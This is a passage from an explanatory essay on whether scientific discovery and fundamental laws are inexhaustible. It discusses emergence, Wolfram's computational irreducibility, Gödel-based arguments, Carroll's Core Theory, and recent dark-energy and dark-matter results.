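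Nielsen sees the same pattern in matter. Schoolchildren learn about three phases (solid, liquid and gas), but physicists have found many others. These include superconductors, superfluids (which flow without friction) and quantum Hall states (which appear in thin layers of electrons in strong magnetic fields). Nielsen expects physicists to find many more and eventually to design new ones.

Proteins are perhaps Nielsen's best example, because they already exist. Biologists know of hundreds of millions of them, nearly all made from just five elements. One of them, kinesin, walks along filaments inside cells, carrying cargo. Scientists have written tens of thousands of papers about haemoglobin and similar molecules but, according to Nielsen, still do not fully understand them. He compares the known proteins to a library of machines from an alien civilisation, which people have barely begun to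 study.

From such cases he concludes that humanity is near the bottom of the technology tree and that nobody will ever explore most of it. If so, civilisations may end up on quite different branches. Creatures that relied on hearing instead of sight, for example, might develop different ideas. Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability could still be right if the unexplored branches mostly lead to the same capabilities by other routes.

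Patel asked whether there are infinitely many principles as deep as Noether's theorem, which links each continuous symmetry of the laws of physics to a conserved quantity such as energy. Nielsen replied that he did not know and had only "speculation and instinct". His examples show that important ideas can remain undiscovered in a finished theory for decades, but they cannot prove that the supply of such ideas is infinite, because any number of past discoveries is compatible with a large but finite total.

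### Why small-scale laws do not reveal large-scale ones

Anderson's 1972 essay gives a physical reason why some discoveries stay hidden. It argues against the "constructionist" hypothesis that someone who knew the fundamental laws could reconstruct the universe from them. He later called the essay an early attack on naive reductionism in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Philip W Anderson*.

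His explanation begins with ammonia, a molecule in which one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms form a pyramid. The laws that govern the molecule are the same for both sides, so the nitrogen could equally well be above the hydrogens or below them. It passes between the hydrogens and back about 30 billion times a second by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets particles cross barriers they lack the energy to get over. Averaged over time, the molecule therefore has the same symmetry as the laws.

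A larger molecule such as sugar, with around 40 atoms, can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form but never switches between them. Living things make only one of the two. The laws allow both, so nobody could deduce from the laws alone which form a plant contains. That depends on the history of life. Anderson calls this broken symmetry, meaning that a system is less symmetrical than the laws it obeys.

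In very large systems, broken symmetry produces new kinds of behaviour. The laws of physics treat every point in space alike, but a crystal has atoms at some points and gaps at others. The atoms hold one another in this pattern, so the solid is rigid and moves as a whole when somebody pushes it. No single atom has this rigidity. Strictly speaking, the sharp change from liquid to solid exists only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Anderson wrote that a physicist deriving this change from scratch would have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite one.

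Physicists usually notice the large-scale pattern first and connect it to the laws afterwards. They long pictured the atomic nucleus as a featureless ball, until some realised around 1950 that it could be shaped like a football or a plate. This idea was based on everyday intuition and required no new fundamental law.

Such ideas can lead to technology. In 1962, Brian Josephson predicted that a current could flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating layer without any voltage. Anderson thought Josephson would probably not have discovered this effect, now named after him, without understanding the broken symmetry in superconductors. Anderson expected the effect to play a great role in future computers, and many of today's quantum computers use Josephson junctions as their basic components.

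Anderson's argument does not show that there are infinitely many emergent laws. The hierarchy of sciences in his essay, from particle physics to the social sciences, has fewer than ten levels. He also thought that magnets, liquid crystals and many other materials follow one general scheme, which suggests that a few principles might cover most inanimate matter. That scheme soon proved incomplete. In 1982 experimenters discovered the fractional quantum Hall effect, and theorists found that the states behind it can differ without breaking any symmetry. Physicists needed a new concept to classify these states, topological order, which describes patterns in how all the electrons are linked.

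### Wolfram's simple programs

Wolfram, who founded the software company Wolfram Research, offers an argument that is meant to apply to almost any set of rules. His favourite example is Rule 30, a program that colours a grid of cells one row at a time. The colour of each new cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of black (B) and white (W), so eight instructions define the whole program:

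| Three cells above | BBB | BBW | BWB | BWW | WBB | WBW | WWB | WWW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | W | W | W | B | B | B | B | W |

Starting from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows are:

```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

Regular stripes form on the left, but the middle looks random. Wolfram (2019) reported in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that the centre column had not begun to repeat in the first billion rows, and that 50.0025 per cent of its cells were black.

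The eight instructions are all the laws of this small universe. Wolfram asks whether someone who knows them can find the colour of, say, the millionth cell in the centre column without running the program. Some complicated-looking patterns allow a shortcut. The centre column of another of his programs is the Thue–Morse sequence, which never repeats either. Term number 1,000,000, counting from zero, depends only on whether a million written in binary has an odd or even number of ones. It has 20 digits, seven of which are ones, and because seven is odd, the term is 1.

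The obvious way to find the millionth cell in Rule 30 is to work through all the rows, which takes about half a trillion cell updates. Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether any method can find the nth cell in fewer than about n steps, a question that was open in 2019. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict it with much less work than it takes to run it.

Wolfram thinks that irreducibility is common because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that nearly all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. A scientist or an AI system trying to predict Rule 30 is also performing a computation, and if it is no more sophisticated than Rule 30's, it has no general way to find the result faster than by running Rule 30 step by step. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram concludes that AI can speed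 up science but never complete it. He also trained a neural network on 32 million runs of a similar program, and it predicted the simple parts well and the complicated parts badly. The network was tiny, with about 800,000 parameters, so this result is weak evidence about modern AI, though the theoretical argument does not depend on the network's size.

Even irreducible systems have some predictable features. In Rule 30, for instance, the leftmost cell of every row is black. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, calls such features "pockets of computational reducibility" and holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many. A scientific law is one such pocket, because it lets people predict one aspect of a system without simulating all of it. An invention is another, because it has to behave predictably enough to be useful. He argues that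 because there are infinitely many pockets, there will always be more to discover and invent.

Mathematicians have proved part of this. Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and later theorists proved that some problems cannot be solved quickly. How often nature behaves like this is less certain. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram wrote that he "strongly" suspected that most complex-looking behaviour is irreducible.

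Infinitely many pockets also do not guarantee infinitely many useful ones. In Rule 30, each diagonal stripe on the left depends only on itself and the two stripes outside it, so every stripe must eventually repeat. The infinitely many stripes therefore give infinitely many predictable facts, but hardly anyone would want to know most of them.

### Half a century of invention under one rule

Hobbyists have spent more than fifty years building things with the fixed rules of the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. The game also uses a grid of cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Wolfram treats the hobbyists' work as a case study in innovation in *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century*.

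In 1970, Game of Life enthusiasts found a "glider gun", a pattern that fires a small moving shape every 30 steps. They found two more guns within a year, and then none until 1990. By the end of the 1970s, some thought they had already found the easy patterns. Faster computers and the web revived the hobby, and in the 1990s people built a pattern that generates prime numbers and another that runs the Game of Life inside itself. No one found a gun that fires every 15 steps until 2024, and the busiest period for new patterns came after 2020.

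This history is a good argument against treating a dry spell as the end of a field, but one of the field's problems did come to an end. For decades, people tried to build oscillators, patterns that return to their starting state after a fixed number of steps, for every possible number of steps. They filled the last gap in 2023. Anyone can still look for smaller oscillators, but the original problem is solved. Wolfram accepts that people might run out of objectives, even though inventions will never run out.

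### Deutsch on what knowledge can achieve

David Deutsch makes the most sweeping claim of the four. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. Roughly, his reasoning is that if no law forbade a physical change, such as reversing the effects of ageing, but nobody could ever bring it about, however much they knew, then that failure would be a regular feature of the world. Such a regularity would need an explanation, and the explanation would be a law of nature that forbids the change, which contradicts the starting assumption. So either a law forbids the change, or people lack only the knowledge to make it.

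Deutsch thinks that even a lack of raw materials usually results from a lack of knowledge. Even in intergalactic space, a cube the size of the solar system contains over a billion tonnes of matter, mostly hydrogen. People who knew how could collect the hydrogen, use nuclear fusion to turn it into energy and heavier elements, and build a space station with scientists on board. On this view, it hardly matters that there are few elements, because people could make what they needed from hydrogen.

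The claim is less informative than it sounds, because it does not guarantee that anyone can find the knowledge. No law of physics prevents a thief from typing the correct 256-bit key to an encrypted file, but a thief who had to guess would face about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try. Deutsch can reply that the laws do forbid finding the key by guesswork with limited time and energy. The principle then holds, but deciding whether something is "not forbidden" already involves answering much of what people want to know when they ask whether it is feasible.

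The principle also does not imply that invention is endless, since the list of permitted changes could be finite. Deutsch argues for endless invention separately, on the grounds that every explanation contains errors and gaps, and that solving one problem reveals others. Newton's theory explained the orbits of the planets but left people wondering how the Sun could pull on the Earth across empty space. Einstein answered that question, and his theory raised new ones about what happens inside black holes. Deutsch adds that a final explanation would be a bad one, because nobody could explain why it was true instead of some alternative.

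The history of science supports his claim that explanations contain errors, but not necessarily his view of how large those errors are. Explanations could keep improving forever through smaller and smaller corrections, as in Feynman's picture of physicists chasing less and less interesting discrepancies.

### Endless discoveries of shrinking value

The main objection to all four thinkers is that discoveries might continue forever but matter less and less. If the first discovery in a field is worth 1 unit and each later one is worth half as much as the previous one, their total value never exceeds 2. If the values instead fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit but extremely slowly. It takes 12,367 discoveries to pass 10 units and more than 270 million to pass 20. An endless series of discoveries could therefore have a limited total value, or produce progress too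 slow to notice.

Patel put a version of this objection to Nielsen. Patel had taken a course on complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are to compute, and came away thinking that the field's groundbreaking period had given way to cataloguing. Wolfram makes a similar concession about technology in general. He writes that there will always be more computations to do, but people may not care about them, and AI might automate everything they do care about.

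Nielsen replies that people cannot see every available idea, so they do not find the best ones first. He compares science to a dessert buffet that somebody keeps restocking, so a better dessert may appear after the guests have eaten the best of the first batch. Computer science grew out of obscure questions in the philosophy of mathematics. Public-key cryptography, which now protects online banking, came decades after the field's founding theory. These examples are good evidence against a steady decline in the importance of discoveries, at least over a century, but they cannot rule out a decline over a much longer period.

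Another late discovery came in mathematics in November 2026. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers and widely considered the most important open problem in the field. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that accepts only steps that follow from a short, fixed list of logical rules. So a major result can still emerge from rules that people have known for a long time. But Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone would ever understand it. Deutsch values explanations above bare facts, so by his standard much of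 the discovery has still to be made.

Another reply is that people's purposes grow along with their technology. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram points out that people once knew about magnetic rocks but had no use for magnetism. They later used it in compasses, then in motors and computer memory. Many phenomena that seem useless for today's purposes may also become useful later.

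This reply is more convincing for some purposes than for others. The desire for new music or new mathematics may have no limit, but once doctors can prevent a disease completely, nobody needs a better way to prevent it. Wolfram also suggests that the growth of purposes may itself have a limit. If people kept expanding what they could understand and want, they might eventually change so much that they no longer existed in any sense they would now recognise.

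Deutsch would question whether anyone can know that future discoveries will be minor. He argues that nobody can foresee the content of future knowledge, because foreseeing it would mean already having it. In 1936 nobody could have put a value on public-key cryptography, because nobody had thought of it. But for the same reason, nobody can know that future discoveries will be major.

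## The view that there is no last law

The physicist David Bohm and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher doubted that science would ever have a complete list of the fundamental laws, whereas Nielsen, Anderson and Wolfram can all accept that the list might be short. Bohm thought that every law fails somewhere, and that nature may contain an unlimited variety of things for new laws to describe. Rescher thought that scientists could always find new phenomena by exploring more extreme conditions, but at increasing cost. The physicists Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking argued from a theorem in logic that physics would never be complete.

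### Bohm's infinite variety

Bohm is best known for a 1952 version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. In *Causality and Chance in Modern Physics*, Bohm (1957) attacked mechanism, his name for the view that nature consists of a limited number of basic kinds of things with fixed qualities and final laws. A mechanist can accept infinitely many atoms, but not infinitely many kinds of thing.

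Bohm made three criticisms of mechanism. Physics had repeatedly overturned the mechanists' expectations, most recently with relativity and quantum theory. No experiment could show that a law was final, because the law might fail just outside the conditions tested. And treating a law as final went against the scientific habit of testing everything. He admitted that none of this proved mechanism wrong, since the true final theory might lie beyond the reach of current research.

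Bohm's alternative was the "qualitative infinity of nature", the view that each law holds only over a limited range of conditions and to a limited accuracy. Beyond those limits, other factors matter, and they need their own laws. His main example was the atom. Physicists had found electrons and a nucleus inside it, then protons and neutrons inside the nucleus, and he expected all these particles to have further structure.

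He was partly right. In 1964 theorists proposed that protons and neutrons consist of smaller particles, called quarks, and experiments later confirmed it. But no experiment has found any parts inside an electron. Quarks also simplified physics, because dozens of apparently separate particles turned out to be combinations of a few kinds of quark. Finding a deeper layer of matter can therefore shorten the list of basic things as well as lengthen it.

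Bohm also rejected the idea that later laws must bring smaller and smaller corrections. A correction that is tiny under some conditions can be enormous under others. Relativity changes Newton's figure for the kinetic energy of a car on a motorway by less than one part in a hundred trillion. But it implies that a gram of matter at rest contains about 25 million kilowatt-hours of energy, which nobody could have learned from Newton's laws.

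Bohm used life insurance to explain how an incomplete law can work well for so long. Insurers can predict the average lifespan of a large group without knowing what will kill each member, because the causes of death are numerous and mostly independent. The predictions fail when an epidemic or a war links the deaths. A law of physics likewise leaves out countless influences, and it works only while their effects roughly cancel.

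In 1957, Bohm thought that the pattern of levels might fade out and give way to something quite different, and he left the question to future research. Readers have often taken him to make the stronger claim that there are infinitely many levels, each smaller than the last. The physicist Louis de Broglie described the book that way in its foreword, and *Against the “nightmare of a mechanically determined universe”* (2023) attributes to Bohm an unlimited number of levels of description.

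Bohm recommended assuming infinite variety because scientists would lose nothing by it. They could still use a finite set of laws within any one field, and they would have a reason to go on testing. But physicists who think the number of laws is finite have the same reason to go on testing if they don't know whether they have found them all. Bohm's advice is sound however many laws there are, so it is not evidence that there are infinitely many.

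### Rescher's exploration of extreme conditions

Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, compared research to exploration. In his model, scientists explore a space of physical conditions that vary in temperature, pressure, particle energy and field strength. They start from a "home base" of conditions that human senses evolved to handle. Once they have found what they can there, they need instruments to go further.

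The history of low-temperature physics fits this model well. In 1908 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes liquefied helium at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, and three years later he used it to discover superconductivity. Other physicists found that helium flows without friction at about 2 degrees and discovered the fractional quantum Hall effect below 1 degree. In 1995 a team in Colorado cooled a gas to less than a millionth of a degree, and about 2,000 of its atoms merged into a single quantum state.

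Rescher held that each level of instruments eventually reaches "discovery saturation", when scientists have made the major findings those instruments allow. He borrowed an image from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which a fisherman with a two-inch mesh never catches anything smaller than two inches, however often he casts the net. To make more major discoveries, scientists have to move to the next level, which is typically about ten times as powerful.

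Saturation describes some kinds of discovery better than others. In 1986 two physicists in Zurich found a ceramic that superconducts at about 35 degrees above absolute zero. Laboratories had been able to reach that temperature since the nineteenth century, so the discovery required a new material rather than better cooling. Scientists may run out of new effects to find in familiar materials at a given temperature, but they have tried few of the possible materials at that temperature.

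Reaching the next level usually costs more. Ernest Lawrence's first cyclotron, a 1931 particle accelerator, fit in one hand and cost about $25. It accelerated hydrogen ions to 80,000 electronvolts, a unit physicists use for the energy of single particles. The collider used to discover the Higgs boson cost several billion dollars and now gives each proton nearly 7 trillion electronvolts, about 85 million times as much.

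Absolute limits make the escalation steeper. Rescher called the speed of light and absolute zero "resistance barriers", because each step towards them is harder than the last. The energy of a particle of mass m moving at speed v, where c is the speed of light, is:

E = mc² / √(1 − v²/c²)

A proton at 99 per cent of the speed of light has about 7 times the energy it has at rest. At 99.99 per cent it has about 71 times, and at 99.9999 per cent about 707 times. Cutting the gap between the proton's speed and the speed of light to a hundredth therefore takes ten times the energy. At the collider, protons travel about 3 metres per second slower than light.

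Physicists can keep exploring despite these barriers. A proton's speed has a limit, but its energy has none in this formula, so physicists can keep trying higher energies without the proton ever reaching the speed of light. They can also keep halving a temperature without ever reaching absolute zero. Rescher concluded that scientific discovery has no intrinsic limit, but that it must become more and more expensive.

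Together, the two halves of this conclusion mean that progress can stall without ever being complete. Suppose that each level costs ten times as much as the last. If research budgets grow by 3 per cent a year, scientists can afford a new level about every 78 years. If budgets stay flat, scientists who saved for 10 years to reach one level must save for 100 years to reach the next and 1,000 years for the one after. Rescher also thought that the same amount of new data would add less and less knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* describes his proposed law that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of information, so each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount of knowledge.

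Some costs fall because old instruments get cheaper. Rescher himself mentions the emanation electroscope, a device for measuring radioactivity invented around 1900. It was a research tool for decades, was used in college courses by 1949, and later became cheap enough for high schools. The price of the next level depends on whether instruments get cheaper faster than unexplored conditions get harder to reach.

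Rescher's claim that discovery has no intrinsic limit is less secure than his claim about cost. He assumed that phenomena are spread evenly across the whole range of conditions, but gave no evidence for this. Some proposed theories of particle physics include a "desert", a range of energies spanning about a dozen factors of ten with nothing new to find. And a new phenomenon, such as superconductivity, need not involve a new fundamental law.

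### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems about formal systems. A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, together with rules of reasoning so precise that a computer could check every step. The first theorem shows that if such a system covers the basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers and never contradicts itself, then some true statement about whole numbers cannot be proved within it. The columnist Wolchover (2026) puts this more simply in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, writing that no finite set of axioms can ever give all of mathematics.

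*The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (Feferman, 2006) outlines Gödel's proof. Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. He then constructed a statement, D, which amounts to "there is no proof of D in this system". If somebody could prove D in the system, they could also prove in it that a proof of D exists, which contradicts D. So a consistent system contains no proof of D, which means that D is true. Mathematicians can add D as a new axiom, but the enlarged system will have its own unprovable statement.

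Dyson applied this to physics in a 2001 public debate at Davos with the string theorist Brian Greene. The question was "When will we know it all?", and the organisers asked Greene to argue for "Soon" and Dyson for "Never". Dyson repeated the argument three years later in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the laws of physics are a finite set of rules that include the rules of mathematics, so Gödel's theorem applies to them and "physics is inexhaustible too".

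This argument cannot show that there are infinitely many laws, because one of its premises is that their number is finite. At most, it shows that a finite set of laws has consequences that nobody can derive from it. That would support the view that a few laws allow endless discovery, but it is not a reason to expect another law.

Feferman made a related objection in a letter to The New York Review of Books. If a theory of physics includes arithmetic, Gödel's theorem guarantees that some statements of arithmetic can't be proved or disproved within the theory. But the part of the theory that describes time, mass and charge could still be complete. Feferman added that physicists rarely use the kind of arithmetic in which the problem arises. He still thought science was inexhaustible, because any set of axioms has infinitely many provable consequences and people have proved only finitely many.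 In reply, Dyson thanked him for explaining "why we do not need Gödel's theorem" to believe that science is inexhaustible.

Dyson had earlier presented the idea as a hope. Stöltzner quotes him as saying he would feel disappointed if a finite set of equations could describe all of physical reality. In *Freeman Dyson’s Disturbing Scientific Theology*, Horgan reports a later conversation in which Dyson called the link from Gödel to open-ended physics only "sort of plausible" and granted that people who predict the end of physics may be right in the long run.

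John McCarthy, a pioneer of AI, offered a counterexample in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility* (2004). He imagined physicists living inside the Game of Life, which is possible in principle because its patterns can act as computers. They might discover, or at least guess, the short rule for the survival and birth of cells. Their fundamental physics would then be finished, even though their mathematics could be the same as ours, with the same unprovable statements.

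Hawking's version relies on gravity. He had once suggested that physicists might soon find an ultimate theory, but he said in his lecture *Godel and the End of Physics* (Hawking, 2002) that he had changed his mind. Physicists and their theories are part of the universe they describe, so a physical theory refers to itself, much as Gödel's statement does. Hawking therefore expected any such theory to be either inconsistent or incomplete.

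Hawking added that storing information takes energy, and that too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. The most information a region can hold is proportional to the area of its boundary, or about 10^70 bits for a sphere one metre in radius. Existing theories describe the state of the universe at every point of space, which would take infinitely many bits. Hawking thought that even a theory that respected this limit would probably be incomplete.

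The limit on information restricts how precisely anyone can record the state of the world, but it hardly restricts the laws, which take up only a tiny fraction of 10^70 bits. Self-reference alone doesn't make a theory incomplete either. The Game of Life can simulate itself, yet its rules are short and complete. Hawking himself called the link with Gödel an analogy, and his doubts about an ultimate theory came partly from physicists' failure to find a single formulation of M-theory, the framework that links the different versions of string theory.

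In *Gödel and Physics*, the cosmologist John Barrow sees no reason why Gödel's theorem should stop physicists from finding the laws of nature, but he expects it to limit what they can predict from them. For instance, the mathematicians Newton da Costa and Francisco Doria proved that no general method can determine whether any given equilibrium is stable, even when all the equations are known. Barrow adds that the laws might require only simpler mathematics to which the theorem doesn't apply, such as Euclid's geometry or arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, both of which are complete.

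*Can quantum gravity be both consistent and complete?* (2025) revives the argument by applying Gödel's theorem to a future theory of quantum gravity, along with Alfred Tarski's theorem that such a system cannot define its own notion of truth. It argues that nobody could compute every scientific truth from a final theory. That may be correct, but a theory can be final even if nobody can compute everything from it. In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) makes much the same reply to a follow-up paper, arguing that incompleteness limits what people can know about a system, not what the system can do.

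### How far past layers can be a guide

Without the argument from Gödel, the case for endless laws rests mainly on history. Physicists have found deeper structure at least four times: atoms in ordinary matter, nuclei in atoms, protons and neutrons in nuclei, and quarks in protons and neutrons. But we would expect this record whether the series is endless or about to stop, because physicists who reach a last layer will also have found a deeper one every time before.

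A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how little four cases can prove. If a process has succeeded k times out of k, and nothing else is known about its chance of success, the probability that it will succeed in all of the next n trials is:

(k + 1) / (k + n + 1)

With k = 4, the probability of at least one more layer is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. The probability of at least ten more is one in three, and of at least a hundred more about 5 per cent. The probability falls towards zero as n grows. The figures are only illustrative, because layers of matter are not repeated trials of one process. But they show that someone can reasonably expect another layer without expecting the layers to go on forever.

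### What endless laws would be worth

Even if the series were endless, most of it might be useless to engineers. Barrow considers the possibility of a "bottomless tower of laws" in which only the top significantly affects human experience. Chemical reactions typically involve a few electronvolts per atom, nuclear reactions involve millions, and particle physicists now work with trillions. People have built industries on atoms, electrons and nuclei, but no industry depends on knowing about quarks, though theorists proposed them some sixty years ago. Hawking expected the Standard Model, the present theory of particles and all forces except gravity, to be adequate for all practical purposes for at least a hundred years.

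If discovering each new law took ten times as much energy as discovering the one before, people would eventually be unable to supply enough energy for the next experiment. They would then have a finite set of usable laws, just as if nature had no others. The first premise of the argument from a finite nature could therefore be false without making any difference to technology.

However, a law that takes high energies to discover can take much less energy to use. Ernest Rutherford inferred the existence of the atomic nucleus in 1911 from experiments in which his colleagues fired particles with millions of electronvolts at gold foil. In most nuclear reactors, neutrons with only about a fortieth of an electronvolt split uranium nuclei, and each split releases about 200 million electronvolts. A slow neutron is enough because the uranium already stores the energy. A deeper law could be just as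 valuable if it had similar effects in some available material, but it would have little practical use if its effects appeared only at the energies needed to discover it.

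## Is the list of fundamental laws finite and nearly known?

Physicists have tested ordinary matter thoroughly enough to estimate that there is very little room left for an undiscovered law that would affect it. They know far less about the rest of the universe.

### What physicists have established

Two theories cover nearly everything physicists have measured. The Standard Model describes 17 kinds of particle and three forces: electromagnetism, the strong force that binds atomic nuclei, and the weak force behind some kinds of radioactivity. General relativity describes gravity. The Standard Model's most precise prediction, for the electron's magnetism, agrees with experiment to about one part in a trillion.

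The physicist Sean Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, calls the combination the Core Theory, a name he takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek. It holds under two conditions. Gravity must be weak, which excludes black holes, the very early universe and perhaps neutron stars. And the particles must collide with less than about 100 billion electronvolts, because physicists have thoroughly explored collisions only up to that energy. What counts is the energy of each particle, not the total energy of an object:

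| Situation | Energy per particle, in electronvolts |
|---|---|
| A proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| The bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| The bond between the electron and the nucleus in hydrogen | 13.6 |
| Fusion of two heavy forms of hydrogen | 18 million |
| Carroll's generous limit for everyday life, including sunlight | 1 billion |
| Collisions that physicists have thoroughly explored | 100 billion |

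### Why Carroll thinks the everyday laws are complete

Nothing in Newton's law of gravity indicated where it would fail. Before anyone tested it, it could have broken down for very weak forces, high speeds or antimatter. Carroll argues that the Core Theory is different because it is an effective field theory, which describes particles only up to a chosen energy called the cutoff. Physicists do not know what happens above the cutoff, but they can represent its effects at lower energies by adding terms to the equations. These terms normally shrink in proportion to E/Λ or faster, where E is the energy of the process and Λ is the cutoff. For a chemical reaction at 10 electronvolts and a cutoff of 100 billion electronvolts, E/Λ is one ten-billionth. Unknown physics at high energies should therefore make almost no difference to how known particles behave in a battery or a brain.

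There could still be unknown particles. Suppose a particle X pushed on electrons strongly enough to matter in chemistry. In quantum field theory, a property called crossing symmetry links X bouncing off an electron to an electron and its antiparticle destroying each other to produce an X and an anti-X. If X bounces off electrons readily, collisions between electrons and their antiparticles should also produce it readily, as long as they have enough energy.

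Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tested for such particles in the 1990s by studying the Z boson, which decays almost instantly. Each extra kind of light particle it can decay into shortens its lifetime. The measurements implied 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008, and physicists already knew of three. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 40 billion electronvolts interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Even an interaction of that strength would be far too weak to matter. Trillions of neutrinos pass through each person every second, but only about one in a lifetime interacts with an atom in the body.

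A particle too heavy for accelerators to produce would have to be rare. If each litre of space near the Earth held more than about three particles heavier than 100 billion electronvolts, they would outweigh the dark matter there, and astronomers would have noticed. By comparison, a litre of water contains about 3 × 10^25 molecules.

Light particles could also have escaped detection if each one interacted very weakly but many together produced a force, as happens with gravity. Experimenters have looked for such a force between objects made of different materials. If the force reaches further than a tenth of a millimetre, it must be weaker than gravity. With a range of a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is still only 10^-27 of the strength of electromagnetism, so stray electrical forces would mask it.

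### What the argument leaves out

Carroll offers this as good reason for belief, not as proof. He assumes that quantum mechanics and relativity hold and that widely separated events do not influence each other. The argument could fail if some force depended on how particles are arranged, so that the same protons, neutrons and electrons produced it in a human brain but not in a cantaloupe. Carroll knows of no careful study of this possibility and sees little reason to expect such a force. It would interest engineers more than most loopholes, because materials science consists largely of arranging particles in new ways, but nobody has found a material that clearly requires it.

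The argument concerns only one level of description and places no limit on emergent laws. Someone who accepts it completely may still have no idea how a new superconductor works. It also does not cover extreme conditions that engineers might one day create. Physicists still have to measure about 30 numbers, such as the mass of the electron, because no known law predicts them. A deeper law might explain all 30 without changing any prediction about everyday matter.

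### Dark matter and dark energy

Ordinary matter makes up about 5 per cent of the universe. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, put dark matter at 25 per cent and dark energy at 70 per cent.

The latest hint about dark matter is a single collision in the LUX-ZEPLIN experiment, which monitors 10 tonnes of liquid xenon, nearly a mile underground in South Dakota, for flashes of light that a passing particle might cause. In September 2026, Penn State's *Experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* reported that the team had found one event in 220 days of data that it could not easily explain. Known sources would produce something this unusual about 0.5 per cent of the time, a significance of 2.6 sigma. Physicists normally announce a discovery only at 5 sigma, or about one chance in 3.5 million. If dark matter caused the event, each particle probably has at least 200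 times the mass of a proton.

The event would be odd even if dark matter caused it. The xenon nucleus recoiled with about 248,000 electronvolts, but in the simplest models gentler collisions are much more common, so the team should have seen many of those first. *Quantifying the Impact of Galactic Dark Matter Halo Models on LZ Results* (2026) considers a particle that must absorb a minimum amount of energy in each collision, which would make gentle collisions rarer. *Hunting dark matter* (2026), a review of dark matter experiments, concludes only that the event is intriguing and needs further investigation.

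Dark energy requires no new law if its density is constant, because Einstein's equations already have a place for it, the cosmological constant. If the density changes, physicists will need to explain why, probably with a new field or a change to the theory of gravity. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological constant. To test for change, they usually fit the formula:

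w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to today. In one recent fit that Lahav and Shah list, w₀ is about −0.80 and wₐ is about −0.72. With those values, w is −0.80 now and was −1.16 when the universe was half its present size.

In 2025 the team behind DESI, a galaxy survey that uses a telescope in Arizona, combined its map of 14 million galaxies with data on exploding stars and on the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. The combined data favoured dark energy that changes over time at 4.2 sigma. Researchers have since recalibrated the data on exploding stars, and the figure has fallen to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. Lahav and Shah translate 3.2 sigma into odds of only about 5 to 1.

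The case that dark energy changes over time depends on combining different kinds of measurement. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 joint power spectrum and bispectrum analysis* (2026) finds that the DESI galaxy distances alone are fully consistent with a cosmological constant. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) reports a preference for change of 1.9 sigma when the team added measurements of distant hydrogen gas, and about 3 sigma when galaxy distances are combined with the microwave background. The mismatches in distance are only about 2 per cent, so a small calibration error could matter a great deal.

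The Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, released final results in November 2026 that also fit the standard theory imperfectly, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). *Challenges to the cosmological constant model* (2026) found that adjusting one number, such as the curvature of space or a constant w, could not reconcile that survey's distances with other data. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Lahav and Shah are more cautious, noting that the simplest kinds of new field cannot give a w below −1, which the fit requires for the past, and that changing dark energy does not remove other discrepancies in cosmology.

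### Neutrino masses and quantum gravity

In the original Standard Model, neutrinos had no mass, but experiments since 1998 have shown that they have a little. Physicists can add the masses to the equations in more than one way and do not know which is correct. The laboratory results that Lahav and Shah cite imply that the masses of the three kinds of neutrino add up to at least 0.058 electronvolts, compared with 511,000 for a single electron. In 2025 the KATRIN experiment in Germany set an upper limit of 0.45 electronvolts on the mass of one neutrino.

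Cosmologists can also estimate the total neutrino mass, because it affects how the universe expands. If dark energy is constant, the latest data limit the total to 0.048 electronvolts, below the laboratory minimum. If dark energy changes, an earlier analysis allows up to 0.129. The conflict may be further evidence that dark energy changes, but it is not independent, because an error in the DESI or microwave data could cause both the conflict and the apparent change.

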